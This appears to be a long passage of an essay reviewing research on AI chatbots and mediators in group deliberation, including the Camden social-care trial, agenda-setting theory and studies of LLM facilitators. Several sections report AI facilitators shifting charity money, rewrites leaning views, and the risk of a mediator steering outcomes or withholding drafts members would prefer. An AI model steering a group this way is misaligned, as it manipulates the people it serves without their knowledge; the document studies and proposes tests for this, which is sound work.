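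Each person read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to qualify for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to a chatbot told to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. It helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others wrote a statement alone, guided by the same questions. The rest watched an unrelated video. Afterwards, they discussed the policy in an anonymous text chat, in groups whose members had all spent the seven minutes the same way.

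To compare the discussions, the researchers adapted the Discourse Quality Index, a 2003 scheme for scoring political debate. It has seven parts: how well a speaker justifies a position, what the justification appeals to, respect for groups, respect for other people's demands, respect for counterarguments, consensus-building, and engagement with the conversation. The researchers used a language model to score every relevant message, then averaged the scores for each group. A message like "I'm against it" scores low. In one high-scoring message, the speaker granted that facial recognition has benefits, but argued that searches with a warrant after a crime would provide them without constant surveillance.

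The researchers report differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within each condition:

*d* = (average score in one condition − average score in the other) / standard deviation.

Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and those that had reflected alone (*d* = 0.27). An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference compared with the video. The benefit came from the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, where chatbot groups scored higher than video groups by *d* = 0.38. In the other 88 groups, scores were about the same in all three conditions.

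Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the messages, so the scores may be biased towards the style of argument the chatbot encouraged. They agreed well with another Google model's scores and with human checks on 108 messages, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

The results partly support both sides of the dispute about private reflection. People who reflected alone ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video, as Landemore and Mercier would expect. People who used the chatbot said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people in the other two conditions did. After the discussion, the difference between them and the video watchers was no longer detectable. Li and colleagues suspect that the others gained a similar understanding by talking to real opponents. If so, Sætra is right about the value of direct contact, but the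 experiment cannot confirm this because every group held a discussion.

The chatbot does not seem to have pushed people toward a particular view. Its users changed their minds earlier than other participants, but by the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far in the same direction.

People argued better in the experiment, but no group had to write or adopt anything, so it did not test whether they would draft a better rule. It also did not compare the chatbot with an AI mediator or a human interviewer. Finally, it never mixed people who had reflected with people who had not. A real association would have to do so, because it could hardly make every household talk to a chatbot before a meeting.

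### Learning to draft, and slowing down

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that leaves the drafting to people and uses AI to show them how others might react. An AI interviewer first recorded 90 people in the United States talking about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic applicants over foreign ones. A user writes a policy on one of these topics, and a language model estimates how strongly each interviewee would support it. The screen shows their portraits along a scale from 0% to 100%. Clicking a portrait plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person explaining their experiences and reasons. The user then revises the policy and sees how the portraits move.

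In a trial with 44 students, some used the full tool, which let them hear the voices, and others saw only the distribution of predicted support. Both groups raised predicted support for their policies to about 70–75%. Students with the full tool rated their understanding of other people higher (5.60 versus 4.72), and their policies were more likely to acknowledge opposing views but were not clearly more specific or better justified.

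The students were competing for a $50 bonus for the most popular policies, and one student without the voices described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" to win support. This is the same illusion of consensus, but written by a person. Human drafting therefore does not prevent empty wording if the drafters are writing for a score.

The trial was small and the students practised on recordings, so it is unclear whether they would do better against a neighbour who could answer back. The model's estimates matched the interviewees' own positions 82% of the time on two fixed policies, but that check did not cover the policies the students wrote. Ravi and colleagues present Agora as preparation for deliberation, not a replacement for it.

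Agora makes revision quick, whereas Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, deliberately made AI slower to use. They call their approach "democracy-in-the-loop" and want a group of citizens to be able to see how the system works, argue about it and adjust it while they use it. In the better-known "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, one operator supervises a system and steps in when necessary.

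In 2024, about 70 people at workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin discussed how the European Union could make the labour market's transition to AI fair. Participants had to agree on a single question for a chatbot rather than ask their own. A facilitator typed it in, and the answer appeared on a shared screen. Negotiating the wording led several groups to discuss what they needed to find out before they turned to solutions.

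The designers also let participants see things that chatbot users usually can't. A quiz sorted each person into one of eight types, such as "technology skeptic", and the type changed how the AI framed its answers. Many participants objected that the types were crude and divisive. Participants could also see and select the 30 sources the chatbot drew on. People in Kraków rejected government sources, while those in Madrid were wary of the news media. The answers were bland one-page policy notes, and the groups criticised them for what they left out. The AI does write text here, but the text is meant to be criticised, much like the first American drafts at Camp David.

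The evidence for these frictions is thin. It consists of field notes and interviews with facilitators, with no comparison group, and the participants had nothing to decide. Most participants were policy and civil-society staff, economics students or technology workers, who may enjoy probing a chatbot's flaws more than the average household would. Ohren and colleagues acknowledge that some of the unplanned friction, such as software faults, was merely frustrating.

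### The Camden trial

A trial in the London borough of Camden went further, because it ended with residents writing a text for their council. Demos, a British think tank, designed the trial with partners as the first test of a model called Waves, with money from Google's charitable arm. The topic was adult social care, which supports adults who need help because of age, illness or disability. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases, from September 2025 to March 2026, that alternated between involving many people for a few minutes and a few people for many hours.

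| Phase | Residents | What they did | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,200 | Said what would matter most to them if they needed care | Remesh, an online survey platform |
| 2 | 41 | Heard from experts, ranked priorities and suggested actions | Zoom, and PSi, an audio discussion platform |
| 3 | Over 550 | Commented on a summary of the findings so far | Remesh |
| 4 | 30 of the 41 | Drafted, revised and voted on a text over 12 hours | Zoom |

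The technology did less than its designers had hoped. Remesh can predict which answers other residents would agree with, but the council did not use the predictions because of unresolved technical questions. Residents hardly used KnowMore, an AI tool that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents.

PSi was meant to let small groups run their own discussions, with a nudge for anyone who had not spoken. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* (January 2026), an organiser describes some groups sitting in silence at first, then getting better at running the discussion. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had been able to contribute. Even so, one reported that two others "hardly said a word", and several found discussions of 10 to 15 minutes too long, a complaint the organiser thought rare with a trained facilitator. Starting with cameras on helped participants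 relate to one another later in the audio-only rooms, and several would have liked to keep the video.

The council's final verdict was harsher. It found PSi "not fit for our purpose" because staff still had to facilitate and had to check the AI's analysis by hand. The panel had also used PSi to rank 71 suggested actions, in rounds so short that some people may never have discussed some of the actions. The council went back to video calls for the last phase.

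There the 30 residents wrote a list of what they expected from individuals, the community, care workers, the council and the national government. For each expectation, they had to state what it was, why it mattered and how anyone could tell it had been met. This kind of drafting is supposed to teach people about trade-offs. Afterwards, 83% said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot, but they had also spent hours with experts, so the drafting can't account for all of that change.

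The panel had decided that 73% support would count as consensus, and all five parts of the list received between 83% and 97%. These figures overstate the agreement. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the report on the results, acknowledges that some groups ran out of time and left tensions unresolved. One expectation is that people should "Act Respectfully & With Kindness", which few would vote against. The thirty people worked without an AI drafter, but they too produced sentences that nearly everyone could accept.

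Palomo Hernández also criticises the Habermas Machine for leaving out the groups that connect a small panel to the wider public. The help local organisations gave the council supports this criticism. Between the second and fourth phases, voluntary groups told the council that residents had said too little about preventing ill health. The final text asks both individuals and the council to do more to prevent it.

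The trial had no parallel panel with an AI drafter, so it cannot show which arrangement would produce the better text. Its practical effect is also uncertain. In July 2026, officials asked the council's cabinet to note the expectations, which will inform a strategy due for approval in 2027. Their paper, also titled *We Care* (2026), says Camden still prefers to meet residents in person or to combine in-person and online sessions.

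### Who is left out

More than 1,500 residents took part in Camden, but only 30 wrote the text. The council credits the high turnout in the open phases to outreach and trusted local organisations as well as technology. The more intensive phases were harder to expand to more people because the council paid every panel member for their time and needed staff and experts at each session.

Part of the obstacle is the number of people. If each of the association's 150 households spoke for two minutes, five hours would pass before anyone could reply. If each household then replied once to every other, there would be 22,350 replies. Goodin saw this as the central difficulty for deliberative democrats, whose ideal depends on conversations that no large society can hold.

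Landemore would settle for an approximation, which Ohren and colleagues say could be one very large online deliberation or many small assemblies with rotating members, with AI helping to translate, facilitate and summarise. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) rejects the assumption that technology can fix the problem. Palomo Hernández argues elsewhere that a small forum should reach the public through parties, associations and other organisations that carry its arguments into wider debate, and that counting participants misses this.

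Organisations can carry arguments to people who were not in the room, but those people still did not take part. The Camden panel had 30 members, picked at random from nearly 800 volunteers. Other residents could comment on the summary in the third phase but not on the wording produced in the fourth. An AI mediator could have collected all residents' objections to that wording before the vote, but it could not have made their neighbours answer them.

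## How far the power to propose decides the outcome

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied how much power committee chairs and school boards gain from writing the proposals that others vote on. Their work suggests that the right to reject a proposal sometimes keeps the proposer close to what the members want and sometimes hardly restrains the proposer at all. A lot depends on what happens if the vote fails. These findings bear on AI drafting because its supporters often answer worries about its influence by saying that a mediator can write whatever it likes, since nothing takes effect until the members approve it.

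### One proposal and a bad fallback

Shapiro and Talmon describe a cooperative with a 20% commission rate whose five members want rates of 10, 15, 18, 22 and 25%. In their scheme, each member's preferred rate is a candidate, and 18% wins. Suppose instead that one proposer picks a rate and the members can only accept it or keep 20%.

The member who wants 18% then decides the result. The current rate of 20% is two points from her ideal, so she will accept anything between 16% and 20%. The members who want 10% and 15% also prefer any rate in that range to the current one, so it would win three of the five votes. A proposal below 16% fails because she votes against it, and a proposal above 20% fails because only two members want a rate that high. A proposer who likes low rates can therefore get just over 16%, while one who likes high rates can keep 20% by proposing nothing, even though three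 members want a cut.

If the current rate were 30%, the same member would be 12 points from her ideal and would accept anything between 6% and 30%. In general, the range runs from the current rate *s* to 2 × 18 − *s*, the rate equally far from the middle ideal on the other side.

| Current rate | Rates a sole proposer could pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | Between 0% and 36% |
| 18% | None |
| 20% | Between 16% and 20% |
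| 30% | Between 6% and 30% |

If the current commission is 30%, a proposal of 7% would pass even though no member wants less than 10%. If there is currently no commission, a proposal of 35% would pass even though no member wants more than 25%. The members vote freely in both cases, and each either gets a rate she prefers to the current one or is outvoted by members who prefer it.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out this logic for a public agency that wants the largest budget it can get. They assumed that the agency knows what the voters want and everyone votes. If the fallback budget is at or above what the median voter wants, the agency can't raise it. If the fallback is lower, the agency can get more than the median voter wants, and the lower the fallback, the more it gets.

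Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can pass a project that every voter would like to make cheaper. The US Congress was then considering zero-base budgeting, a reform under which programmes would have to justify their spending from nothing every few years. Its sponsors wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a fallback of zero strengthens the agency's position when people can't do without its service, because rejecting the agency's budget would leave them with nothing.

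### What school budget votes show

Researchers could test this in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit. The limit was based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. Districts that had spent little in 1916 could be left with almost no budget if voters rejected the proposal, for reasons unrelated to what residents wanted sixty years later.

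*Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) examines votes held there between 1981 and 1986. It finds that large districts used low fallback budgets, and the implied threat of closing schools, to get more money than the median voter wanted. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let a district whose proposal failed spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the districts' ability to threaten voters with the fallback. The second finding is more convincing because the law changed the fallback for existing districts, whereas researchers can only estimate what a median voter wants. Other things may also have changed in those years.

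Community size also seems to matter. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) reports that among 544 New York school districts in 1975–76, large ones behaved more like agencies that maximise their budgets, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps officials find it harder to threaten voters they meet in daily life. If so, the human board of a 150-household association might show similar restraint, but this reason wouldn't apply to an AI mediator.

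### Two budgets that could both pass

A sole proposer has more room when a decision has several parts than when it is a single number, such as a commission rate, even if the status quo is tolerable. Shapiro and Talmon's five freelancers now split their budget equally among marketing, infrastructure and member benefits. They could face either of two proposals, named here for their marketing shares. The 40% budget would give 40% to marketing, 35% to infrastructure and 25% to member benefits, and the 25% budget would give 25%, 45% and 30%. Shapiro and Talmon discuss neither proposal, and the figures below are a new calculation. A member's gain is her utility as they define it, which is how much closer the budget would move to her ideal.

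| Member | Distance to current budget | Distance to 40% budget | Gain | Distance to 25% budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.216 | 0.122 | +0.094 | 0.308 | −0.092 |
| Bob | 0.216 | 0.187 | +0.029 | 0.354 | −0.138 |
| Carol | 0.216 | 0.187 | +0.029 | 0.122 | +0.094 |
| Dan | 0.163 | 0.255 | −0.092 | 0.122 | +0.041 |
| Eve | 0.327 | 0.324 | +0.003 | 0.187 | +0.140 |

Bob's ideal, for example, is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which differs from the 40% budget by 0.10, −0.15 and 0.05, so the distance between them is √(0.0100 + 0.0225 + 0.0025) = 0.187.

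The 40% budget would pass with four supporters and a median gain of 0.029, and the 25% budget would pass with three and a median gain of 0.041. A mediator that alone decides what goes to the vote could therefore set marketing at either level, or go higher or lower. A budget of (0.45, 0.36, 0.19) would pass with Alice, Bob and Carol, and (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) would pass with Carol, Dan and Eve.

The mediator can have this effect without favouring marketing. It would choose the 40% budget if its designers told it to win as many votes as possible, and the 25% budget if they told it to maximise the median gain. Both instructions sound fair, and few members would guess that the choice between them moves 15% of the money. The mediator can't avoid the problem by looking for a budget that everyone supports, because there isn't one. Dan gains only if marketing gets less than a third, and Alice and Bob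 can't both gain unless it gets more than a third.

### Votes that go round in circles

In a straight vote, the 25% budget beats the 40% budget because Carol, Dan and Eve prefer it. But Alice, Bob and Dan prefer (0.28, 0.36, 0.36) to the 25% budget, and Alice, Bob and Carol prefer the 40% budget to (0.28, 0.36, 0.36), so each of the three budgets loses to one of the others.

If the group compares budgets in pairs and drops the loser each time, whoever sets the order picks the winner. A chair who wants 40% for marketing first holds a vote between 25% and 28%. The 28% budget wins, then loses to the 40% budget. The chair can make either of the other two budgets win by changing the order.

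McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied decisions with two or more dimensions in which each member prefers options closer to their own ideal. He showed that for any option, there is almost always another that a majority prefers, and that a chain of proposals, each beating the one before, can then lead from any option to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this to much more general preferences. The chain can even end at an option that everyone likes less than another available option.

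The vote still offers some protection, because McKelvey's method of controlling the outcome works only under certain conditions. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists these conditions, many of which McKelvey had recognised himself. The agenda setter must know what every member wants. Members must vote for every slight improvement without thinking about what comes next. The number of proposals must be unlimited, and the status quo must enter the voting early. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo last, so the final surviving proposal still has to beat it, and the chair can then get no more than Romer and Rosenthal's agency could.

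Feld and colleagues also show that it is much easier to lead a group towards the centre of its members' opinions than away from it. They measure this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the members on either side. When the yolk is small, moving outward takes a long agenda that swings wildly from one side to the other, which members would presumably notice. But an AI mediator weakens some of these limits because, after interviewing everybody, it has more information about their preferences than most chairs do, and it can write another draft with almost no effort.

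Earlier research found that members who think ahead are safer, provided the chair has to announce every proposal in advance. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), the chair instead chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote, and cannot make binding promises about later proposals.

In their example there are four policies and three rounds of voting. The setter likes *w* best, then *x*, *y* and *z*, and *z* is the status quo. One voter ranks the policies *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, the second *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and the third *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. All three voters prefer *z* to *w*, but the setter still gets *w* by proposing *y*, then *x*, then *w*.

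Far-sighted voters go along with this because they reason backwards from the last round. In that round, the setter will propose whatever she likes best among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one, so the group would move from *z* to *y*, from *y* to *x*, or from *x* to *w*. By the same reasoning, with two rounds left, the group ends at *x* if it starts from *z* and at *w* if it starts from *y*. Approving *y* in the opening round therefore leads to *w*, and rejecting it leads to *x*. Two of the three voters prefer *w* to *x*, so they approve. All three would be happier staying at *z* than ending at *w*, but everyone knows that two of them would abandon *z* for *y* in the last round.

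Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda setter with enough rounds always gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer to it. When members prefer policies closer to their own ideal, this condition almost always holds for decisions with three or more dimensions and usually fails for those with fewer. A setter can therefore gain by bundling a simple question with others, even settled ones. She also needs a deadline, because her power shrinks when negotiations can go on forever and members can reopen the matter.

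A full rewrite of an association's bylaws has dozens of dimensions and probably a date for the final vote, and an AI that redrafts after each round works much like this setter. But the result assumes that the mediator pursues a goal of its own through several binding votes and that members calculate perfectly. It is best read as a warning about a procedure, and it offers little evidence of what any existing mediator does.

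### Dividing a sum of money

These models let only one party make proposals. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Baron and Ferejohn (1989) instead have a randomly chosen member propose how to divide a fixed sum. Under a closed rule, the members vote on the proposal immediately. If it fails, a proposer is again chosen at random, and the sum is worth only a fraction δ of its previous value.

The class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) set out the solution. A member who votes no can expect an average share of 1/*n* in the next round, worth δ/*n* today, so that is the price of a vote. The proposer buys the (*n* − 1)/2 votes needed for a majority and keeps

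1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

With five members and δ = 0.8, the proposer keeps 68%, two others get 16% each, and two get nothing. The proposer keeps at least half in a group of any size.

Real proposers keep less than the theory predicts. In Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer's (2002) experiment, *Bargaining in Legislatures*, which has the same title as the theory it tests, groups of five students divided $25 with δ = 0.8. The theory predicts that the proposer will keep $17, but in the divisions that passed, proposers kept an average of $8.30. An equal share would have been $5. Voters turned down every offer below $4.

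However, the proposers learned to keep more. They shared almost equally in the early rounds, but by the last five of 15 elections they kept $9 to $10, and about two-thirds of proposals gave two members next to nothing. A test of a proposer's power that stops after one session could easily miss this change.

Under an open rule, another randomly chosen member can either send the proposal to a vote or amend it. This gives the proposer a reason to please more people, since anyone left out might get to amend it. Proposers in the experiment kept $6.21 on average, and 25% of first proposals failed to pass in the opening round, compared with 4% under the closed rule.

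Baron and Ferejohn predicted both the fairer shares and the delay, but Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, think Baron and Ferejohn overestimated what amendments can do. A member might want to amend a proposal but still vote for it to avoid another round, whereas Baron and Ferejohn assumed that anybody who would amend it would also vote against it. The proposer then needs to satisfy only enough members to have a fair chance that one of them decides whether the vote goes ahead. The proposer shares the advantage with whoever makes that decision, delays are longer than Baron and Ferejohn thought, and the division is less equal. Sometimes every member, before knowing who would propose, would expect to do better without amendments.

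The problem is milder in small groups. Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small representative committee amend freely, then putting its text to everyone for a yes-or-no vote. That would limit the delay, but members outside the committee could again only accept or reject a single text.

### What weakens a proposer

The easiest protection is an acceptable fallback, as Oregon's safety net shows. An association could provide that if new bylaws fail, the old ones stay in force, with fixes to the few clauses everyone agrees are broken. This protects members from a bad bargain but makes change harder.

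Another way to limit the proposer's power is to put the members' own ideals on the ballot. When the vote is on the commission rate, this removes an outside proposer's power completely, because no other rate can beat the middle member's 18%. But it doesn't restrain a mediator at all when the freelancers divide their budget. None of their five ideals can pass, so either the 40% or the 25% budget would beat them all.

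Shapiro and Talmon ran simulations to count how often some other option would outscore every member's ideal, excluding groups in which nothing could pass. In groups of five, this happened 97% of the time for budgets with four categories, 69% for boards chosen from eight candidates, and 63% for rankings of five priorities. In groups of 21, the rate rose to 99% for budgets but fell to 36% for boards and 32% for rankings. This suggests that an outside drafter could nearly always propose a budget that outscores every member's ideal, but could do the same much less often when a larger group picks a board.

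Adding rival proposals limits a mediator's power over the outcome, even though adding people's ideal budgets does not. If one mediator submits the 40% budget and somebody else submits the 25% budget, the latter wins by 0.041 to 0.029, whatever the first mediator wanted. If Alice then adds the midpoint between her ideal and Carol's, (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), it wins with about 0.044 and returns marketing to 40%. Each new rival leaves the other proposers less to exploit. The winner isn't always the proposal that hurts people least, since the 40% budget had the most supporters but comes last.

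The scheme also takes away the power to choose the order of votes. It scores every proposal against the same status quo, so proposals can't beat each other in a circle. But this holds only within one decision. If the freelancers adopted the 25% budget, it would be the status quo next year, and Alice, Bob and Dan would vote to replace it with the 28% one.

The right to amend gives members less power than it appears to if they vote to waive it. *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks, 1999) models a committee that proposes a bill to a legislature, which then decides by majority whether to allow amendments. When the bill has more than one dimension, the majority almost always bars them, presumably because the members who like the bill don't want anyone to reopen it. An association that wants amendments should therefore write the right to amend into its procedure before it sees the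 draft.

### What these protections leave untouched

Someone still has to choose what the freelancers vote on. If they voted on each category separately, the middle ideal in each would win, giving 30% to marketing, 40% to infrastructure and 20% to benefits. This result differs from both of the mediator's budgets and leaves 10% of the money unassigned, so someone would have to propose what to do with it.

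Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was to meet once and choose its aircraft by majority vote. A few hundred possible fleets were still in contention, and feelings about them were strong. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a real chance to influence the choice. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they conclude that within some range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not know how wide that range is.

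The power to withhold drafts is harder to guard against. The Habermas Machine discards 60 of every 64 statements before people vote. If a mediator had found both of the freelancers' budgets and shown only the 40% one, that budget would have passed by four votes to one and looked like broad agreement. The count shows that members prefer the text to the status quo, but not whether they would have preferred a draft the mediator discarded.

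Finally, alternatives can be hard to word. Romer and Rosenthal attribute all of their agency's power to "barriers to entry" in drafting alternatives, and for bylaws the barrier is high. While any freelancer can type three numbers that add up to one, few householders can write a competing set of 30 clauses that fit together, and fewer will read one. AI could exploit this barrier, but it could also lower it, since a household unhappy with the mediator's rental clause can ask a chatbot for another. The household would still need a right to put that clause on the ballot, and its neighbours would need time to compare the two.

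Romer and Rosenthal ended by asking whether competition for the proposer's position would bring the result back to what the median voter wants, or would still leave the proposer with some power. When AI drafts the proposals, the answer probably depends on how much the competing drafters differ. Five chatbots that all favour a cap of 60 nights would give the members five drafts with the same cap.

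### How to measure the power in practice

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would form groups with similar opinions and give them the same question, the same fallback and the same number of rounds, but different mediators. One mediator might aim for the most votes and another for the highest median gain. Groups given the same mediator will also reach different results by chance, so the measure has to subtract that:

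steering = average distance between outcomes under different mediators − average distance between outcomes under the same mediator.

A result near zero would mean that the members' preferences decide the outcome and the mediator hardly matters. Frechette and colleagues' experiment is a good template because it changed only the rule and paid people according to what they agreed. The same design could test the protections one at a time, for example by letting some groups only accept or reject a text while others can submit rival texts, or by giving some groups a worse fallback. If steering fell when groups could submit rival texts, the association would know that this right was worth defending.

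The discarded drafts need a separate test. The mediator would have to keep them all, and after the decision researchers would ask members to choose between the adopted text and each draft in a random sample. The adopted text can be expected to lose sometimes, because when a decision involves several dimensions, nearly every text loses to some alternative. But if one mediator's adopted texts lose to its discarded drafts far more often than another mediator's do, the first mediator is withholding drafts that members would have chosen.

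## Whether an AI mediator can be neutral

Comparing mediators can show that the choice of mediator matters, but it can't reveal a bias they all share. To detect such a bias, a group needs some idea of what a neutral mediator would do, and people use "neutral" in at least four ways.

People who call a mediator neutral may mean that it has no stake in the outcome, as when a Greek town asked a foreigner to write its laws. They may mean that it treats the parties equally, so that in a dispute over rentals, an owner who wants 90 rental nights a year gets as much attention as a neighbour who wants none. They may mean that it has no effect on the outcome, so that an association adopts the same clause it would have adopted without a mediator. Or they may mean only that the parties see it as fair.

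A mediator can be neutral in one of these ways and not in others. A language model gains nothing from a rental clause, but it may still describe one side's reasons more warmly. If two talkative residents usually dominate a meeting, giving everyone equal time will probably change the decision. And people can trust a mediator that treats them unfairly if they can't see how it works. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a paper on AI writing help and that year's Swedish election, notes that political neutrality has competing meanings, and that removing all political judgement from an AI is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable.

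Having no effect is the hardest of the four to defend as a goal, since a group has no reason to use a mediator that changes nothing. It matters more whether the mediator changes the outcome only in ways the group has agreed to, such as by giving everyone equal time.

### Whether a mediator answers for the result

Human mediators have also argued about neutrality. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, Susskind (1981) contrasted labour disputes with environmental ones. Both sides of a labour dispute take part in the negotiations and will bargain again in a few years, so a deal that satisfies both is usually good enough. But when the dispute is over a dam, many of the people it will affect, including some not yet born, are absent from the negotiations.

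Susskind concluded that environmental mediators should take responsibility for protecting absent people, for making the agreement fair and stable, and for the precedent it sets. They should probably withdraw if one party wants a deal that is unjust to anyone else, including people outside the negotiation. He accepted that mediators who do this might no longer appear neutral.

Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that a commitment to neutrality is what makes someone a mediator. He asked who had authorised the mediator to judge the outcome, and compared Susskind's mediator to a philosopher-king. He argued that mediators can't speak for absent people because they don't know who those people are or what they would have said.

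One of Susskind's examples was a congressman who had publicly backed one side before mediating a dispute over a water project near Denver. Stulberg thought the parties might hide their fallback positions from such a mediator and wonder whether he had arranged the agenda, or even the meeting times, to suit his own view. Stulberg also imagined an employer and a union agreeing on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. He wrote that a neutral mediator should ask them whether the policy is lawful and whether they could defend it as a general principle. If they still want it, the mediator can resign, but as a matter of personal conscience rather than as part of the job.

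Both men expected even a good mediator to have some effect. Stulberg describes a neighbour who demands that a "young hoodlum" not play his stereo between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The mediator turns this into a proposal that the youth may play it every day from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. Both versions allow the same hours, but the youth is more likely to accept the second. A language model also makes such choices of wording whenever it writes.

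Stulberg's question about authority is at least as hard to answer for an AI, since the members of an association have usually had no say in how a company trained it. But an AI that chooses which drafts to show can't be the mediator he proposes instead, one with no view of the outcome. It needs a rule for choosing, such as most votes or highest median gain, and any such rule depends on a judgment about what a good outcome is.

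An association can answer Stulberg's objection by choosing the rule before the mediator starts work. It could also tell the mediator to point out how each draft would affect people without a vote, such as tenants who aren't members. That would give Susskind part of what he wanted without letting the mediator decide what tenants deserve.

### A neutral facilitator that moved money

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured what happens to a group's decision when an AI joins the discussion. In November 2025, they had 879 people in groups of three help divide $7,200 among nine real charities. The AI facilitated the discussions but did not draft proposals.

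Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. In each round, everyone divided the money alone, chatted with the group by text for five minutes, and then divided the money alone again. The group's decision was the average of the three final answers. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence over where the $7,200 went, which gave people a reason to look for agreement.

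The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, each with a short prompt to help the group reach consensus. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two sets of instructions with having no facilitator. With one set, Gemini summarised the discussion. With the other, it looked for problems such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and tried to correct them, often by asking a question. Both sets told it to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of its own. Each group tried all three conditions in random order.

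| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus during the round (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from people per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| AI's share of all words | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| Inequality in speaking (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
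| Money for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Facilitation did not significantly raise consensus, but there was little room for it to do so because the typical group without a facilitator already ended in complete agreement. In the first experiment, consensus rose by 28 points with Claude, 26 with Gemini and 17 with GPT-5 mini, each with a standard error of about four points. The differences between models may therefore be due to chance.

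Some of the money did go to different charities. An equal split would give each charity in a round 33%, so a loss of 5.5 percentage points is about a sixth of that share.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators did this by repeating people's proposals. When one person suggests an unusual split and the AI restates it in a tidy summary, the split looks more official and the others start from it. The shifts tended to be larger for charities where people's allocations varied more, which fits this explanation. In one chat from the first experiment, Gemini combined the group's preferences into a 50/50/0 split that left one charity with nothing.

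Repetition alone doesn't explain why the Global Fund for Women lost money on average, because an unusual proposal can be high or low. Perhaps most of the unusual proposals for this charity were low, or perhaps the AI repeated the low ones more often.

The evidence for steering is also weaker than the evidence on consensus. Parisi and colleagues designed the study to measure consensus and call the steering analysis exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 comparisons, so one could look significant by chance. But the result for the Global Fund for Women has a p-value below 0.001, which is unlikely to arise by chance even among 18 comparisons.

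A bigger worry is that each group discussed each charity only once, so the result compares roughly 75 groups with 75 different ones, whose members may have been less keen on the charity from the start. Measuring how far each group moved from its own first answers would account for that difference. Members of a group also influence each other, so treating them as independent in a statistical test would overstate the certainty of the result.

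Participants preferred having a facilitator all the same. Across the two versions, their most common reason was that it included everyone. Yet people's messages were no more equally distributed than before, and after each round people with a facilitator rated themselves no more heard than people without one. Those who cared most about how the money was divided were the least likely to prefer having no facilitator. A facilitator can evidently seem fair while it shifts money and doesn't get quiet members to say more.

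People have more at stake in a dispute over bylaws than in a five-minute chat about good causes, and they may resist a facilitator's summary more firmly. An AI mediator has more control over the wording than these facilitators had, because it writes the text itself. But members can read that text before they vote on it, whereas few would notice which remarks a summary had repeated.

### How a lean gets into a draft

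A mediator has to restate what people tell it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether language models can do this without changing the opinion. They gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics and told them to write an improved post while preserving the original voice and meaning. They scored each text's stance before and after the rewrite, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). With a few exceptions, the models shifted the texts in a consistent direction on each topic, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

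Google's Gemma 3 made people's posts more favourable on every topic in one dataset except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so this looks more like a general bias towards positive wording than a partisan bias. It could still matter to an association, because a positive tone helps whichever side is proposing something.

The scores come from embeddings, so a change of wording can look like a change of view. But the scores moved in the expected direction when the researchers told the models to adopt particular ideologies, so they measure views at least in part.

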